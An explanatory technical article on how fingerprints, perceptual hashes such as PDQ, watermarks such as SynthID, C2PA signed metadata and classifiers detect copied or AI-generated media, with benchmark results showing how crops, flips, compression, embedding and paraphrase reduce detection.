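# How Simple Edits Defeat Provenance and Safety Filters

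## How systems recognise copied, AI-made and harmful content

Platforms and AI companies run automated systems to recognise copies of items that someone has already identified, material that an AI model produced, and material that breaks a law or a platform's rules. These systems use five techniques. Cryptographic hashes and fingerprints let a system compare a file with records of known items. Watermarks carry information that a maker hid in the content, and signed metadata carries information that a maker attached to the file. Classifiers categorise content by what it shows or says. All five must handle *transformations*, which are changes to a file or text that leave its content much the same to a person. A system has *invariance* to a stated set of transformations if its output stays the same under them.

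Someone trims the left edge of a photograph of a street market, mirrors the picture and saves it again as a JPEG, a format that discards fine detail to keep files small. Most people would call the two versions the same photograph. Which of the five techniques would still recognise the edited version?

### Five kinds of recognition

A *cryptographic hash* is a short code that a fixed procedure computes from every bit of a file. Designers want the smallest change in the file to scramble the code, and NIST's *FIPS PUB 180*, the US standard for these procedures, states that any change will very probably produce a different code. A platform can store the hash of the original photograph instead of the photograph itself and still recognise an identical copy with practically no risk of error. But it cannot use the hash to recognise the edited copy. Saving the picture again would have defeated the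 match, even without the trimming and mirroring.

A *fingerprint* is a short code that a procedure computes from content without adding anything to it. The procedure is meant to give similar items similar codes. A fingerprint made of bits is a *perceptual hash*. *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), by the UK communications regulator Ofcom, describes a simple method that turns a picture grey, shrinks it, divides it into a five-by-five grid, and writes 1 for each block brighter than the average and 0 for each darker block.

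A version with eight blocks, in two rows of four, is small enough to follow by hand. If the market photograph gives 1100 in the top row and 1000 in the bottom row, its hash is 11001000. Saving it as a JPEG barely changes the brightness of each block. Perhaps one block that was close to the average crosses it, and the code becomes 11001100. The two codes differ in one position, so their *Hamming distance* is 1, and a system that accepts small distances will report a match. Mirroring reverses each row and gives 00110001, at distance 6 from the original. Two random codes differ in four positions on average, so by this measure the mirrored photograph resembles the original less than a random picture does on average. Singhi, Yadav and colleagues (2025) explain in *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* that cropping shifts the grid, so the blocks no longer line up with the same parts of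 the scene.

The hashes in real use are longer. *MONET* (2026), an open image dataset, uses a 64-bit hash to find duplicates. The procedure shrinks a picture to 32 by 32 grey pixels, converts it into a sum of wave patterns, keeps the 64 coarsest patterns, and records whether each one's strength is above or below the median. Because this removes fine detail, mild compression and resizing barely change the hash, but flips, crops and colour shifts still do. Meta's PDQ hash works similarly but has 256 bits. Singhi and colleagues instead use a neural network trained to describe a picture in nearly the same way after a crop or colour change, and turn that description into bits.

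Every fingerprint system compares each query against a *registry*, a stored collection of codes, so an item that nobody has registered has nothing to match. A match also does not establish what a picture shows. According to Ofcom, two very similar photographs of different hamburgers may match, while two very different photographs of the same hamburger should not.

A *watermark* is a hidden signal added to content, during or after its creation, for a matching detector to read. It may carry a *payload*, bits such as an identifier. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes the system that marks Google's AI-generated imagery. An encoder adds the signal to a finished picture, and a decoder later looks for it without the unmarked version. The watermark must therefore be added before release, but detection needs no stored copy. An ordinary camera photograph of the market would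 carry no watermark. If the picture came from a generator that marks its output, the signal is in the pixels, so removing the file's metadata does not affect it. Whether the decoder still finds it after the trimming and mirroring depends on which changes its designers prepared it for, and Gowal and colleagues report little agreement in the field on which transformations to test.

*Signed metadata* is a signed record of origin that travels with the file. The main standard comes from C2PA, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which calls these records Content Credentials. A camera, an editing program or an AI service writes statements about the file's origin and edits, adds a cryptographic hash of the content, and signs the record with a private key. Verification software then checks the signature and recomputes the hash. Because this is an exact hash, any change to the content,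 however small, breaks the match.

The market photograph's record then depends on the editing program. A program that supports the standard would sign a new record that lists the trim and the flip. One that does not may leave an old record that no longer matches the photograph, or no record at all. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study, that some social media sites also remove metadata on upload and that a screenshot does not keep it. For such cases C2PA provides *soft bindings*, which are watermarks or fingerprints that software can use to find the signed record in an online store. This recovery works only as well as the watermark or fingerprint does. Even an intact record shows only who signed the file and that nobody has altered it since, not whether the content is true.

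A *learned classifier* is a model trained on labelled examples to sort content into categories, such as AI-generated or violent. It needs neither a registry entry nor a mark, so it is the only one of the five techniques that can flag a harmful picture nobody has seen before, or the output of a generator whose maker doesn't mark it. However, it cannot identify the market photograph as a copy of a particular picture. Mirroring the photograph is unlikely to change the result of a classifier that sorts pictures by what they show. Classifiers that detect AI-made pictures often depend on faint traces of the generation process, which resizing and compression can destroy, as Singhi and colleagues note.

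### Thresholds and the two error rates

Checking a cryptographic hash or signature gives a yes or no. Fingerprint comparisons, watermark detectors and classifiers produce a number, so someone has to choose the cut-off for a match, called the *threshold*. The *detection rate* is the share of items a system should recognise that it does recognise. The *false-match rate* is the share of unrelated or unmarked items that it wrongly reports as matches. Ofcom calls these the true positive rate (or recall) and the false positive rate.

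If an ordinary edit flips each bit of an eight-bit hash with a probability of one in eight, an altered copy differs from the original by one bit on average. For unrelated pictures, we can treat each bit as a fair coin toss, as Singhi and colleagues do for their own test. Of the 256 possible codes, one is identical to the registered code, 8 differ from it in one bit, 28 in two and 56 in three.

| Largest distance accepted | Detection rate | False-match rate |
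|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34% | 0.4% |
| 1 | 74% | 3.5% |
| 2 | 93% | 14% |
| 3 | 99% | 36% |

Each looser threshold in the table catches more altered copies but also accepts more unrelated pictures. The mirrored photograph is at distance 6, and a threshold loose enough to match it would accept 247 of the 256 possible codes, so loosening the threshold doesn't work for mirrored copies. A system can instead check flipped and rotated versions of each query along with the original, but this gives an unrelated picture several chances to match by accident.

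Longer codes make the trade-off much easier in theory. If the bits of a 64-bit hash behaved like coin tosses, an unrelated picture would land within one bit of a given code fewer than four times in a billion billion. Yet *MONET* shows groups of unrelated images only one bit apart, among them striped patterns and small objects on plain backgrounds, because pictures with the same broad layout get nearly the same code. The coin-toss formula is therefore a poor guide to real collections, and measuring false matches on real unrelated items is safer. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) does this in its protocol for testing fingerprints, which sets the threshold on one half of a pool of unregistered items and checks it on the other half.

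Two false-match rates are easy to confuse. The pair-level rate is the share of comparisons between a query and an unrelated registry entry that wrongly match. The query-level rate is the share of unrelated queries that match at least one entry. With a pair-level rate *p* and a registry of *N* items, an unrelated query produces *Np* false matches on average. If *p* is one in ten million, a registry of 100,000 items yields about one false match per hundred unrelated queries, and a registry of ten million yields about one per query. A threshold that works for a small registry can therefore become unusable as the registry grows.

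Alerts are also less reliable when the target is rare. If a million uploads include 100 altered copies of registered items, a system with a detection rate of 93% and a query-level false-match rate of 0.1% will raise 93 correct alerts and about 1,000 wrong ones. Its *precision*, the share of alerts that are correct, is below one in ten, even though both rates look respectable. In its *Draft guidance on appropriate proportion of human review for intimate image abuse*, Ofcom accordingly expects more human review where a service sets its matching to favour recall (the detection rate).

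The same arithmetic applies to watermarks. A verifier can count how many decoded bits match the expected payload and set a threshold on that count. Kazempourradi and colleagues calculate that a 16-bit payload cannot reach a false-match rate of one in a million, because even a perfect match occurs by chance once in 65,536 tries. For a classifier, the threshold applies to a confidence score. A detection rate means little without the false-match rate, since a system could detect every target by flagging everything. Gowal and colleagues follow the usual practice of reporting detection at a fixed, low false-match rate.

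### Four classes of transformation

Some transformations *change values* but leave everything in place. Examples include compression, blur, added noise and changes to brightness or contrast, as well as changing the volume or lowering the bit rate of sound. Fingerprints that keep only coarse structure handle these changes well. Watermarks are more vulnerable because the hidden signal is itself a small change of values, and compression is designed to discard small differences that people do not notice.

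Flips, rotations and crops move or remove parts of an image. The remaining pixels may keep their exact colours, but a system that compares images position by position will compare the wrong pixels. Cutting a short excerpt from a recording, or speeding it up, similarly changes when sounds occur. Systems can handle these edits by comparing several arrangements, realigning the copy first, or using a model trained on moved and cropped examples.

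A third group of edits *embeds the item in something else*, such as a photograph in a captioned meme, a clip in one corner of another video, or an image in a screenshot that also shows the app's buttons. Fingerprints are usually computed from a whole file, so most of the fingerprint now reflects the surroundings. According to Ofcom's overview, such fingerprints are unsuited to finding one component within a larger picture. A classifier may still detect the embedded item if enough of it is visible.

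Finally, a person or a program can *re-express* the content. Paraphrase and translation do this to text. *Regeneration* works on any medium by passing content through a generative model that rebuilds it with nearly the same appearance or meaning. A good translation can keep every claim in a paragraph while replacing every word, which leaves little for a system to detect if it matches words or reads a watermark in the choice of words. Text also has fewer alternative methods available. Young and colleagues note that C2PA metadata fits only text in suitable containers, such as PDF and Office files, and that all text watermarks are vulnerable to paraphrase.

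Real edits often combine the classes. The market photograph was cropped, flipped and compressed, and photographing a screen adds perspective distortion, blur and a frame.

Deciding which edits leave content "much the same" also takes judgement. C2PA separates non-editorial transformations, such as re-encoding and scaling, from editorial ones, which alter the intent or meaning of the content. A crop can be either kind. Trimming a strip of sky changes nothing important, but trimming out the second person in a quarrel may change the meaning of the picture. Designers therefore do not always want invariance. Someone searching for copies wants the crop to make no difference, while someone checking a news photograph wants to know that it was cropped. The cryptographic hash in signed metadata serves the second purpose, but it does not distinguish harmless edits from misleading ones, because re-encoding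 an image breaks the hash just as swapping a face does.

### Three levels of intent

The same transformation can also happen for different reasons. *Routine processing* is what happens to files in ordinary sharing, with no intent to evade anything, such as when a messaging app shrinks a picture, a video site re-encodes a clip, or a user converts a file. The likely changes are limited and fairly predictable, so a developer can measure them and train for them. A failure rate for routine processing is an average over ordinary files.

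In a *casual edit*, a person deliberately alters the item but knows little or nothing about the system. Someone might mirror a picture because it looks better, add a caption for a joke, or crop out a logo in the vague hope that a filter will miss the copy. Casual edits vary more than routine processing, and nobody checks whether a particular edit defeats the system.

A *deliberate attempt by someone who knows the system* differs from routine processing because that person looks for whatever change works. A system that survives 99 edits out of 100 does well under routine processing but may still fail against an adversary who finds the hundredth. How much the adversary knows makes a large difference. Singhi and colleagues distinguish full access to a model's internal workings from only being able to send it queries. Even queries help an adversary who can try again after each refusal, so Young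 and colleagues advise detector operators to limit the number of queries and withhold confidence scores. The adversary may also want to cause a false match. A forged watermark can make a genuine photograph look AI-made, or attach a trusted source's name to a picture that the source never published.

Evidence about one level of threat does not carry over to another. Kazempourradi and colleagues say their watermark tests measure survival of ordinary distribution, not security against a motivated adversary, and Gowal and colleagues likewise treat robustness to everyday use and security against malicious use as separate requirements. Similarly, an attack that uses full knowledge of a model to compute a tiny, tailored change to each pixel reveals little about the effect of uploading an image to a social network. Young and colleagues see value in watermarks and fingerprints for recovering stripped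 records when the adversary is a hobbyist, but expect the most capable adversaries, such as state actors, to be able to undermine signed metadata, watermarks and fingerprints alike.

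## Benchmarks of fingerprint matching after ordinary edits

PDQ, Meta's 256-bit perceptual hash, is the easiest fingerprint to study closely because Meta (then Facebook) published its code in August 2019 and several groups have tested it since. Facebook's *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019) credits much of the design to an older hash called pHash and explains that hashes let companies share information about material such as terrorist propaganda without needing the original files. Because of how the hash is calculated, PDQ matches compressed copies almost every time and cropped copies hardly ever.

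### How PDQ turns a picture into 256 bits

Cole (2026) describes the procedure in *Similarity at scale*. The software shrinks the picture to at most 512 by 512 pixels and replaces each pixel's colour with its brightness. It blurs the result and reduces it to a grid of 64 by 64 values. It then uses the *discrete cosine transform* to express the grid as a sum of wave patterns. The software keeps the strengths of 256 coarse patterns, arranged 16 by 16, and writes 1 for each strength above the median and 0 for the rest.

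The transform is easiest to follow on a single row of the grid. If the brightness values are *x*₀ to *x*₆₃, the strength of pattern *k* is

*X*ₖ = Σ *x*ₙ cos(π*k*(2*n* + 1)/128),

where the sum runs over all 64 positions *n*. Pattern *k* has *k* half-waves across the row. Pattern 1 runs from light on the left to dark on the right, pattern 2 runs from light to dark and back to light, and higher patterns are finer. A row that resembles a pattern gives a large positive strength, and a row that resembles its negative gives a large negative one.

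CSDN's *Facebook的PDQ与TMK+PDQF*, on a Chinese developer site, reproduces part of Facebook's technical paper on PDQ. Because the median splits the strengths in half, every hash has 128 ones and 128 zeros unless the picture is nearly blank. Hashes of unrelated pictures differ in 128 bits on average, and nearly always in 90 to 160. Facebook's engineers got good results by counting two pictures as a match when their hashes differed in 30 or fewer bits.

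JPEG compression mostly affects fine detail that PDQ averages away, so a bit flips only if the strength it encodes was close to the median. In Cole's example, compressing a picture to a fifth of its file size changed 2 of the 256 bits and resizing it changed 10, while an unrelated picture differed in 120.

A crop has a different effect, because the software stretches whatever remains over the same 64-by-64 grid. Suppose the market photograph from the previous section shows a row of awnings whose light and dark stripes repeat five times across the picture. Five repeats are ten half-waves, so pattern 10 is strong. If someone keeps only three fifths of the width, three repeats remain, and the strength moves to pattern 6. Every other feature of the scene shifts in the same way, so many of the 256 bits encode something new. Rotating the picture tilts the stripes, so they no longer fit a purely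 horizontal pattern and their strength spreads over many combinations of horizontal and vertical waves.

Mirroring a picture replaces position *n* with 63 − *n* in the formula, which multiplies *X*ₖ by (−1)ᵏ. The even-numbered patterns keep their strengths and the odd-numbered ones change sign. If the median is close to zero, a change of sign flips the bit. About half of the bits then change, so the mirrored picture's hash is as far from the original's as an unrelated picture's would be. But the changes follow a regular pattern. McKeown (2025), in *Beyond Hamming Distance*, found this pattern in the hashes of 20,000 photographs, as alternating rows or columns of reliable and unreliable bits. McKeown removed the mirroring problem completely for PDQ and pHash by changing only how software compares two hashes, and concludes that some apparent weaknesses of hashes may really be weaknesses of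 Hamming distance. Cropping had a less regular effect, with the coarser patterns more reliable than the finer ones. McKeown found no visible spatial pattern in NeuralHash, Apple's hash based on a neural network.

Dalins, Wilson and Boudry (2019), in *PDQ & TMK + PDQF*, tested PDQ on 225,887 images from Australian police investigations. After a change of file format, 99.96% of the images still matched, but cropping or rotating an image pushed the distance between its fingerprint and the original's towards that of a random pair. Dalins and colleagues argue that investigators can reasonably treat cropping and rotation as attempts to defeat detection. That may be suitable for criminal material, but people also crop ordinary photographs to fit a frame or a page, so a provenance service cannot dismiss these edits as hostile.

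The same split appears in CT scans. *Dataset Collections* (2026) describes a test of perceptual hashes on 883 scans, meant to find duplicates among medical datasets. The hashes matched 96.2% of scans after the researchers clipped the range of intensities, but fewer than 9% after small spatial changes.

### Fingerprints from trained networks

*Learned descriptors* become invariant to edits through training, whereas PDQ relies on averaging. A neural network turns a picture into a vector of several hundred numbers or more, and software compares two vectors by the angle between them. During training, the designers adjust the network so that edited versions of the same picture produce vectors that are close together, while different pictures produce vectors that are far apart. Including crops among the edits makes the network's output depend less on where things sit in the frame.

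SSCD is a descriptor built specifically to find copies, and its training encouraged similar output for an image before and after heavy edits. The winning descriptor in the 2021 Image Similarity Challenge, a contest to find edited copies among a million reference images, had the same purpose. DINOv2 is a general-purpose image network. Its training also encouraged similar output after crops and colour changes, but not for copy detection, and its vectors largely describe what a picture shows. This helps after a severe crop, but it also risks matching two different photographs of the same object, which a copy detector should avoid.

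In a benchmark published in October 2026, Kazempourradi and colleagues compared compact hashes, such as the ISO-standard ISCC code, with learned descriptors under the same false-match limit. They say they know of no earlier study that had done this. They tested 21 image methods on a registry of 98,985 product photographs from Amazon listings. For queries, they applied 35 transformations to each of 2,000 registered originals. They also applied these edits to unregistered pictures and used half of those pictures to set each method's threshold.

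For some methods, the table gives both top-1 retrieval and the detection rate. *Top-1 retrieval* is the share of queries for which the search ranked the right original first, whatever its score. The *detection rate* also requires the score to pass a threshold set for one false match in ten million comparisons.

| Fingerprint | Top-1 retrieval | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 challenge winner | 91.9% | 75.5% |
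| SSCD (smaller version) | 92.9% | 71.2% |
| DINOv2-B (larger) | 87.2% | 65.0% |
| DINOv2-S (smaller) | 87.7% | 61.2% |
| PDQ, eight variants | 62.3% | 54.6% |
| PDQ | 57.9% | 49.5% |
| ISCC Image-Code, 64 bits | 55.8% | 42.7% |

"Eight variants" means the software compares all the flipped and quarter-turned versions of a query with the registry, which makes PDQ invariant to exactly those edits. Dalins and colleagues expected the extra comparisons to raise the chance of false matches considerably. Here the variants raised detection by about five percentage points at the same false-match limit. The ISCC Image-Code is the image part of ISCC, the only open multi-media standard among the nine fingerprints on C2PA's list of soft-binding methods.

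These averages weight every edit equally, so they do not predict the share of copies a particular platform would miss. Compression, resizing and changes of colour or brightness caused almost no ranking errors for most methods. PDQ would do much better than 49.5% on a service that mainly receives re-encoded files, and could do much worse on one that receives many memes and screenshots.

Hashes fall behind learned descriptors almost entirely on geometric edits. After a central crop that removed about half of the picture's area, top-1 retrieval was 0% for PDQ and 12% for the ISCC code, against 91% for DINOv2-S and 98% for SSCD. Tilting the picture also reduced PDQ to 0%. The ISCC software trims plain borders before it computes the code, so it found every copy with an added border, and no other hash worked reliably on that edit. But it ranked the right original first for only 52% of noisy copies,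 compared with 100% for PDQ.

Training helped much less with pictures placed inside other pictures. The challenge winner retrieved the original 58% of the time when an image was placed at half size on top of another photograph. For images inside a screenshot template, the best result was 18%. The hashes found none in either case. A whole-picture fingerprint still mostly describes the surroundings, even when the network has become better at matching crops.

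Changes to part of a picture had a milder effect on ranking. Kazempourradi and colleagues made 6,000 images with one altered region, for example by pasting in part of another photograph or erasing an object. SSCD still ranked the original first for 97.9% of them and PDQ for 74.6%, but the scores fell. When the altered region covered a quarter of the picture, only a third of SSCD's scores passed the threshold at which 1% of unregistered queries falsely match.

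This gap between ranking and detection affects how to read other evaluations. OpenCLIP, a network that links images to text, ranked the right original first for 86.4% of queries, close to DINOv2, but its detection rate was only 35.6%. DinoHash, the 96-bit hash that Singhi and colleagues derived from DINOv2, ranked the right original first for 76.9% of queries and had a detection rate of 23.7%. Singhi and colleagues had reported average bit accuracy 12% higher than that of earlier hashes and watermarks, and a better balance of detection and false matches. But they calculated their false-match rate from the coin-toss formula, while the later benchmark measured it on real pictures. The two studies also used different images and edits, so the formula may not explain the whole difference.

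The choice of test images affects the comparison too. Kazempourradi and colleagues repeated their image test on part of the 2021 challenge dataset and measured average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a method scores right matches above wrong ones. The challenge winner scored 0.92 and DINOv2-S 0.44, compared with 0.82 and 0.70 on the product photographs. The designers of the specialised copy detectors trained them using the same software library that produced the challenge's edits, so published results on that dataset probably exaggerate the detectors' lead.

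The benchmark is entirely the work of employees of Original Pictures Technologies, a company that develops content-provenance software. They disclose this, and state that the company developed none of the methods and has no commercial relationship with those who did. They have also published their code and per-query results, so others can check the ranking. The benchmark leaves out two of the best-known hashes, PhotoDNA and NeuralHash. Microsoft licenses PhotoDNA only for child-safety work, and the available copy of NeuralHash comes from an Apple device and has no licence. The strongest learned descriptors are difficult for a company to adopt, because their designers trained them on data restricted to non-commercial use.

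Learned descriptors do much worse against an adversary who computes changes to defeat a particular network. In *Double Down on Defense*, Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026) attacked eight learned hashes with full knowledge of each and prevented a match in 98.6% of attempts on average, before they added a defence with a certified radius. Kazempourradi and colleagues also tried to make unrelated pictures match a chosen registered one. They succeeded for every picture they tried against the challenge winner, but for no more than 6% against PDQ. They attribute this to the copy detector's similarity score, which changes smoothly as the pixels change. That smoothness helps the score survive ordinary edits but also lets an adversary steer a picture towards a target in small steps.

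### False matches and the size of the registry

Loosening the threshold would recover more edited copies, but it would also raise the pair-level false-match rate *p* and therefore the average number of false matches per unrelated query, which is *Np* in a registry of *N* items. This formula holds even when comparisons are not independent, because averages add either way. The chance that a query has at least one false match is at most *Np*, or 1 if *Np* is larger, and can be much smaller. For example, a picture of a plain white mug might match a hundred other white mugs, which adds a hundred false matches but only one affected query.

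The detection rates above are based on a false-match limit of one in ten million, which suits a registry of about 100,000 items. With ten million items, an operator would need a limit of one in a billion to keep false matches as rare.

Tightening the limit on false matches to one in a hundred million lowered SSCD's detection rate from 71.2% to 69.7% and DINOv2-S's from 61.2% to 57.1%. The 64-bit versions of pHash and the ISCC code could not meet this limit at any threshold, because too many unrelated pictures had identical codes. Longer codes leave more room to set a threshold, but length is not all that matters. Under the looser limit, compressing the DINOv2-S vector to 256 bits, the size of a PDQ hash, reduced its detection rate from 61.2% to 51.9%. That is slightly below PDQ with eight variants, although the compressed vector ranked the right original first far more often (83.2% against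 62.3%).

This benchmark is too small to set a reliable threshold for a false-match rate of one in a billion. The half used to set thresholds contained 27,684 unregistered queries, which makes about 2.7 billion comparisons with the registry. At that rate, fewer than three comparisons would be false matches. The benchmark requires at least five, and the lowest rate it reports is one in a hundred million. An operator with tens of millions of items would therefore have to run a larger test or extrapolate from increasingly rare false matches.

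### Near-copies in a catalogue

Real collections also contain many nearly identical items that their owners consider distinct. In the Amazon listings, sellers reuse one piece of artwork on cases for different phone models, or show the same ring with a different stone. Before scoring, Kazempourradi and colleagues removed 6,015 background images and 486 unregistered query images under a rule that flagged two pictures as copies if any of PDQ, SSCD or DINOv2-B rated them extremely similar. They then repeated the evaluation with a rule that required two of the three methods to agree, and again with no images removed.

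| Fingerprint | Any one method flags the pair | Two methods must agree | No removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 challenge winner | 75.5% | 66.5% | 21.2% |
| SSCD (smaller version) | 71.2% | 51.2% | 21.7% |
| DINOv2-B | 65.0% | 53.7% | 19.9% |
| PDQ, eight variants | 54.6% | 52.3% | 22.3% |
| PDQ | 49.5% | 47.1% | 21.4% |

All three columns use the same fingerprints and edits, and top-1 retrieval is nearly the same in each, but the thresholds are different. If a near-copy of a registered design counts as a false match, the operator has to set the threshold strictly enough to reject it, and that threshold also rejects most cropped or covered copies of the original. When no near-copies are removed, the choice of method hardly matters.

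The middle column is perhaps more informative about the methods. SSCD loses 20 percentage points there and PDQ only about two, which nearly closes the gap between SSCD and the hashes. A learned descriptor that ignores changes in colour or framing also tends to ignore the small differences between two products. Among 216 comparisons involving recoloured or re-mounted versions of registered photographs, SSCD matched 139 and PDQ 31. Wholly different photographs of the same product were much less of a problem. No method wrongly matched more than 0.7% of them at the threshold that gives 1% false matches among unregistered queries.

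Three of the tested methods were also used to help decide which false matches to discard, which may slightly inflate their results in the first column. But the challenge winner was not used for this and still came first.

Whether matching a near-copy is an error depends on the purpose of the match. A moderator who has banned an image would usually want the recoloured version to match too, but a provenance service that attaches one seller's signed record to another seller's picture has made a mistake. Kazempourradi and colleagues recommend that services either group variants of a design under one registry entry or treat a match only as a pointer to possible records.

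An obvious remedy is to compare the query with the stored original in more detail before accepting a match. The researchers tried this with a standard geometric check, in which software finds distinctive points in both pictures, such as corners, and counts how many line up after correcting for movement, scaling and rotation. A match needs both a good fingerprint score and enough aligned points.

For DINOv2-S, the detection rate was 60.9% with the geometric check and 61.2% without it when the researchers held false matches on the threshold-setting half at or below their earlier level. A looser fingerprint threshold combined with a light check found 79.3% of copies, but it also falsely matched 16% of the unregistered queries. Requiring enough aligned points to eliminate false matches in the threshold-setting half cut detection to 20.6%. False matches are hard to remove because two phone cases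 with the same artwork also line up geometrically. The check can confirm that two pictures share content, but not that they show the same registered item.

The check has some use for an operator whose main concern is wrong matches. For DINOv2-S, a moderate requirement reduced wrong matches from 180 to 104 among 26,820 queries and lowered the detection rate by less than one percentage point. For PDQ, wrong matches fell from 267 to 134.

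### Sound recordings and video

Audio fingerprints fail on different edits, for related reasons. The open-source systems Chromaprint and audfprint can both recognise a short excerpt, because they store many small codes for each recording and search for a run of them that matches one position in the original. Chromaprint's codes record which musical notes are present over time, and audfprint's record the times and frequencies of prominent peaks in the sound. The ISCC Audio-Code condenses a whole file into one code, so cutting the file to an excerpt changes the code.

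Kazempourradi and colleagues tested six audio methods with 20 transformations on an index of 6,350 recordings. Compression and moderate noise had little effect on the systems that recognise individual recordings. The table shows top-1 retrieval for two edits that were more revealing. It also shows the overall detection rate at a threshold set to give false matches on 1% of unregistered queries. NMFP is a neural network trained on music, and CLAP is a general network that describes what a recording sounds like.

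| Fingerprint | Five-second excerpt | Raised pitch | Overall detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| NMFP | 100% | 6% | 86.2% |
| Chromaprint | 100% | 1% | 70.4% |
| audfprint | 92% | 7% | 66.0% |
| ISCC Audio-Code, 256 bits | 10% | 1% | 45.4% |
| CLAP | not stated | 91% | 38.6% |

Raising the pitch moves every note and every peak to a different frequency, so the recording no longer matches the stored codes, even though a listener still recognises the song. CLAP tolerates the change because it describes a recording's general character, but this also makes it perform poorly in noise and gives it a low detection rate overall. NMFP's lead warrants some caution because its training data came from the same music archive as the test recordings, and the researchers could not rule out an overlap.

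Duplicates also distorted these results because the archive lists some recordings under two identifiers. Correcting for this raised Chromaprint's detection rate from 36.4% to 70.4%.

The video results are weaker evidence, because the unregistered queries used to set the thresholds came from only 20 clips, many of them from the same few films. Thresholds meant to allow false matches on 1% of unregistered queries allowed them on 3.2% to 6.8%. Only the descriptors that SSCD and DINOv2 computed from individual frames still worked after large crops, rotations and flips. When a clip played at half size inside another clip, even the best method ranked the right original first only 20% of the time.

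## Benchmarks of image, audio and video watermarks after ordinary edits

A fingerprint depends on what a picture already contains, but a watermark's designer chooses what to add and can look for a signal that survives editing. Current designs get most of their robustness from training on edited pictures, so they tend to survive the edits used in training, such as compression and resizing. Many fail after a large crop or a slight rotation, as PDQ does.

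### Training an encoder and a decoder together

*HiDDeN* (Zhu, Kaplan and colleagues, 2018) introduced the approach behind most current image watermarks, which is to train two neural networks together. The first network, the encoder, hides a message in a picture by adding a faint pattern. Software then blurs, crops or compresses the marked picture, or drops some of its pixels. The second network, the decoder, tries to read the message from what is left. The training procedure repeats this for many pictures, adjusting both networks slightly each time to reduce errors.

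If compression erases a pattern, the decoder makes mistakes, and the next adjustments push the encoder towards patterns that survive compression. These adjustments require calculating how a tiny change in the pattern would affect the errors. JPEG hides that effect by rounding numbers off, so Zhu and colleagues trained with smooth approximations of JPEG.

Gowal and colleagues express the same idea as a formula in their account of SynthID-Image, which has marked more than ten billion images and video frames for Google. Training looks for the encoder *f* and the detector *g* that minimise

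E[ℓ(*g*(*τ*(*f*(*x*))), +1) + ℓ(*g*(*τ*(*x*)), −1)], subject to *d*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) ≤ ε.

*x* is a picture, *τ* is an edit drawn at random from the designers' list, ℓ is a penalty for a wrong answer, and E is the average over all the pictures and edits. The first term penalises the detector for missing a marked picture after an edit, and the second for flagging an unmarked one. The condition on the right keeps the visible difference *d* between the original and the marked picture below a limit ε.

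This formula rewards a watermark only for surviving the edits on the list. A network may also cope with other edits, but researchers do not understand well when this happens. Gowal and colleagues found that designers commonly overlook simple edits, including flips, small rotations and some kinds of noise. For example, the tests of the Gaussian Shading watermark left out flips and rotations. Testing each edit only at a single, severe strength can also mislead, because a network may be more vulnerable to a small rotation than to a quarter turn.

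The limit ε on a watermark's visibility matters as much as the list of edits. A more visible pattern is easier to detect after an edit and can carry more bits, so a robustness score means little without a measure of visibility. Gowal and colleagues collected 10,000 human ratings for each of several watermarks. StegaStamp, designed to survive printing and re-photographing, left visible flaws in the largest share of pictures but was also among the best at surviving noise.

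### One threshold for every edit

Gowal and colleagues use a single detection threshold for all edits, because a platform does not know what happened to a file before someone uploaded it. They say that earlier work neglected this and made watermarks look more robust than they were. A tester who sets a separate threshold for each kind of edit can use a loose one for rotated pictures and a strict one for compressed pictures, which a platform cannot do.

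One benchmark compared SynthID-O, a version of SynthID that Google offers to partners, with seven published watermarks. It applied 30 edits at random strengths to 10,000 photographs. Each watermark's detection threshold was set so that the false-match rate on unmarked pictures averaged 0.1% across the most severe versions of the edits. The table shows detection rates for six of the eight watermarks.

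| Watermark | Colour changes | Noise | Spatial edits | Combined edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-O | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| WAM | 81% | 100% | 84% | 96% |
| Video Seal 1.0 | 100% | 99% | 68% | 85% |
| InvisMark | 75% | 92% | 61% | 23% |
| TrustMark-Q | 100% | 100% | 41% | 65% |
| StegaStamp | 100% | 100% | 25% | 50% |

Three of the published watermarks detected nearly every picture after colour changes and noise, but missed between a third and three quarters after spatial edits. SynthID-O's lowest detection rate in the table is 99.96% before rounding. When the researchers combined edits at maximum strength, SynthID-O still detected 98% of pictures, compared with 56% for WAM, the next best.

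These results show that a watermark can survive many ordinary edits, but the size of SynthID-O's lead should be treated with some caution. Google's engineers chose the 30 edits as the set that any large-scale watermark should withstand, and listing and tuning such edits was central to developing SynthID-Image, so SynthID-O was probably better prepared for this test than its rivals. Outsiders also cannot easily repeat the comparison, because Google provides SynthID-O only through partnerships.

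### Checking for a known payload

For most of the rivals, Gowal and colleagues used the number of correctly decoded payload bits as the detection score. This works only if the verifier knows which payload to expect. Kazempourradi and colleagues call it the *expected-payload test*. The verifier decodes *n* bits and reports a match if at least *k* of them agree with the expected payload. If the bits decoded from an unmarked picture behave like fair coin tosses, the probability of a false match is

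*P* = Σ C(*n*, *i*)/2ⁿ, summed from *i* = *k* to *n*,

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* of the *n* bits agree. PixelSeal, a recent watermark from Meta researchers, carries 256 bits. An unmarked picture would match 128 of them on average, with a standard deviation of 8. Requiring 167 matches, almost five standard deviations above the average, gives *P* = 6.2 × 10⁻⁷, or less than one in a million.

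A picture can pass the expected-payload test even with 89 of PixelSeal's 256 bits wrong. Reading an unknown payload is much harder. After ordinary JPEG compression, the PixelSeal setting that scored best overall kept 98.8% of its bits, and every picture passed the expected-payload test. But all 256 bits were correct in only 31.8% of the pictures, so a verifier reading an unknown payload would usually get at least one bit wrong.

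TrustMark, from Adobe, handles this with an error-correcting code. It embeds 100 bits, of which 61 are payload and most of the rest let the decoder correct a limited number of errors. At its default strength, TrustMark returned the exact payload from every picture after the same compression.

However, error correction can make *blind detection*, which looks for a mark without an expected payload, unreliable. TrustMark's blind detector reports a mark whenever it can correct the decoded bits into a valid codeword, which sometimes happens by chance with an unmarked image. Kazempourradi and colleagues tested TrustMark's four variants on 85 unmarked images, both unedited and after three harmless edits. Depending on the variant, the detector reported a mark at least once for 5.9% to 15.3% of the images. The expected-payload test, which required 74 of 100 bits to match, produced no false matches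 on the same decoded bits.

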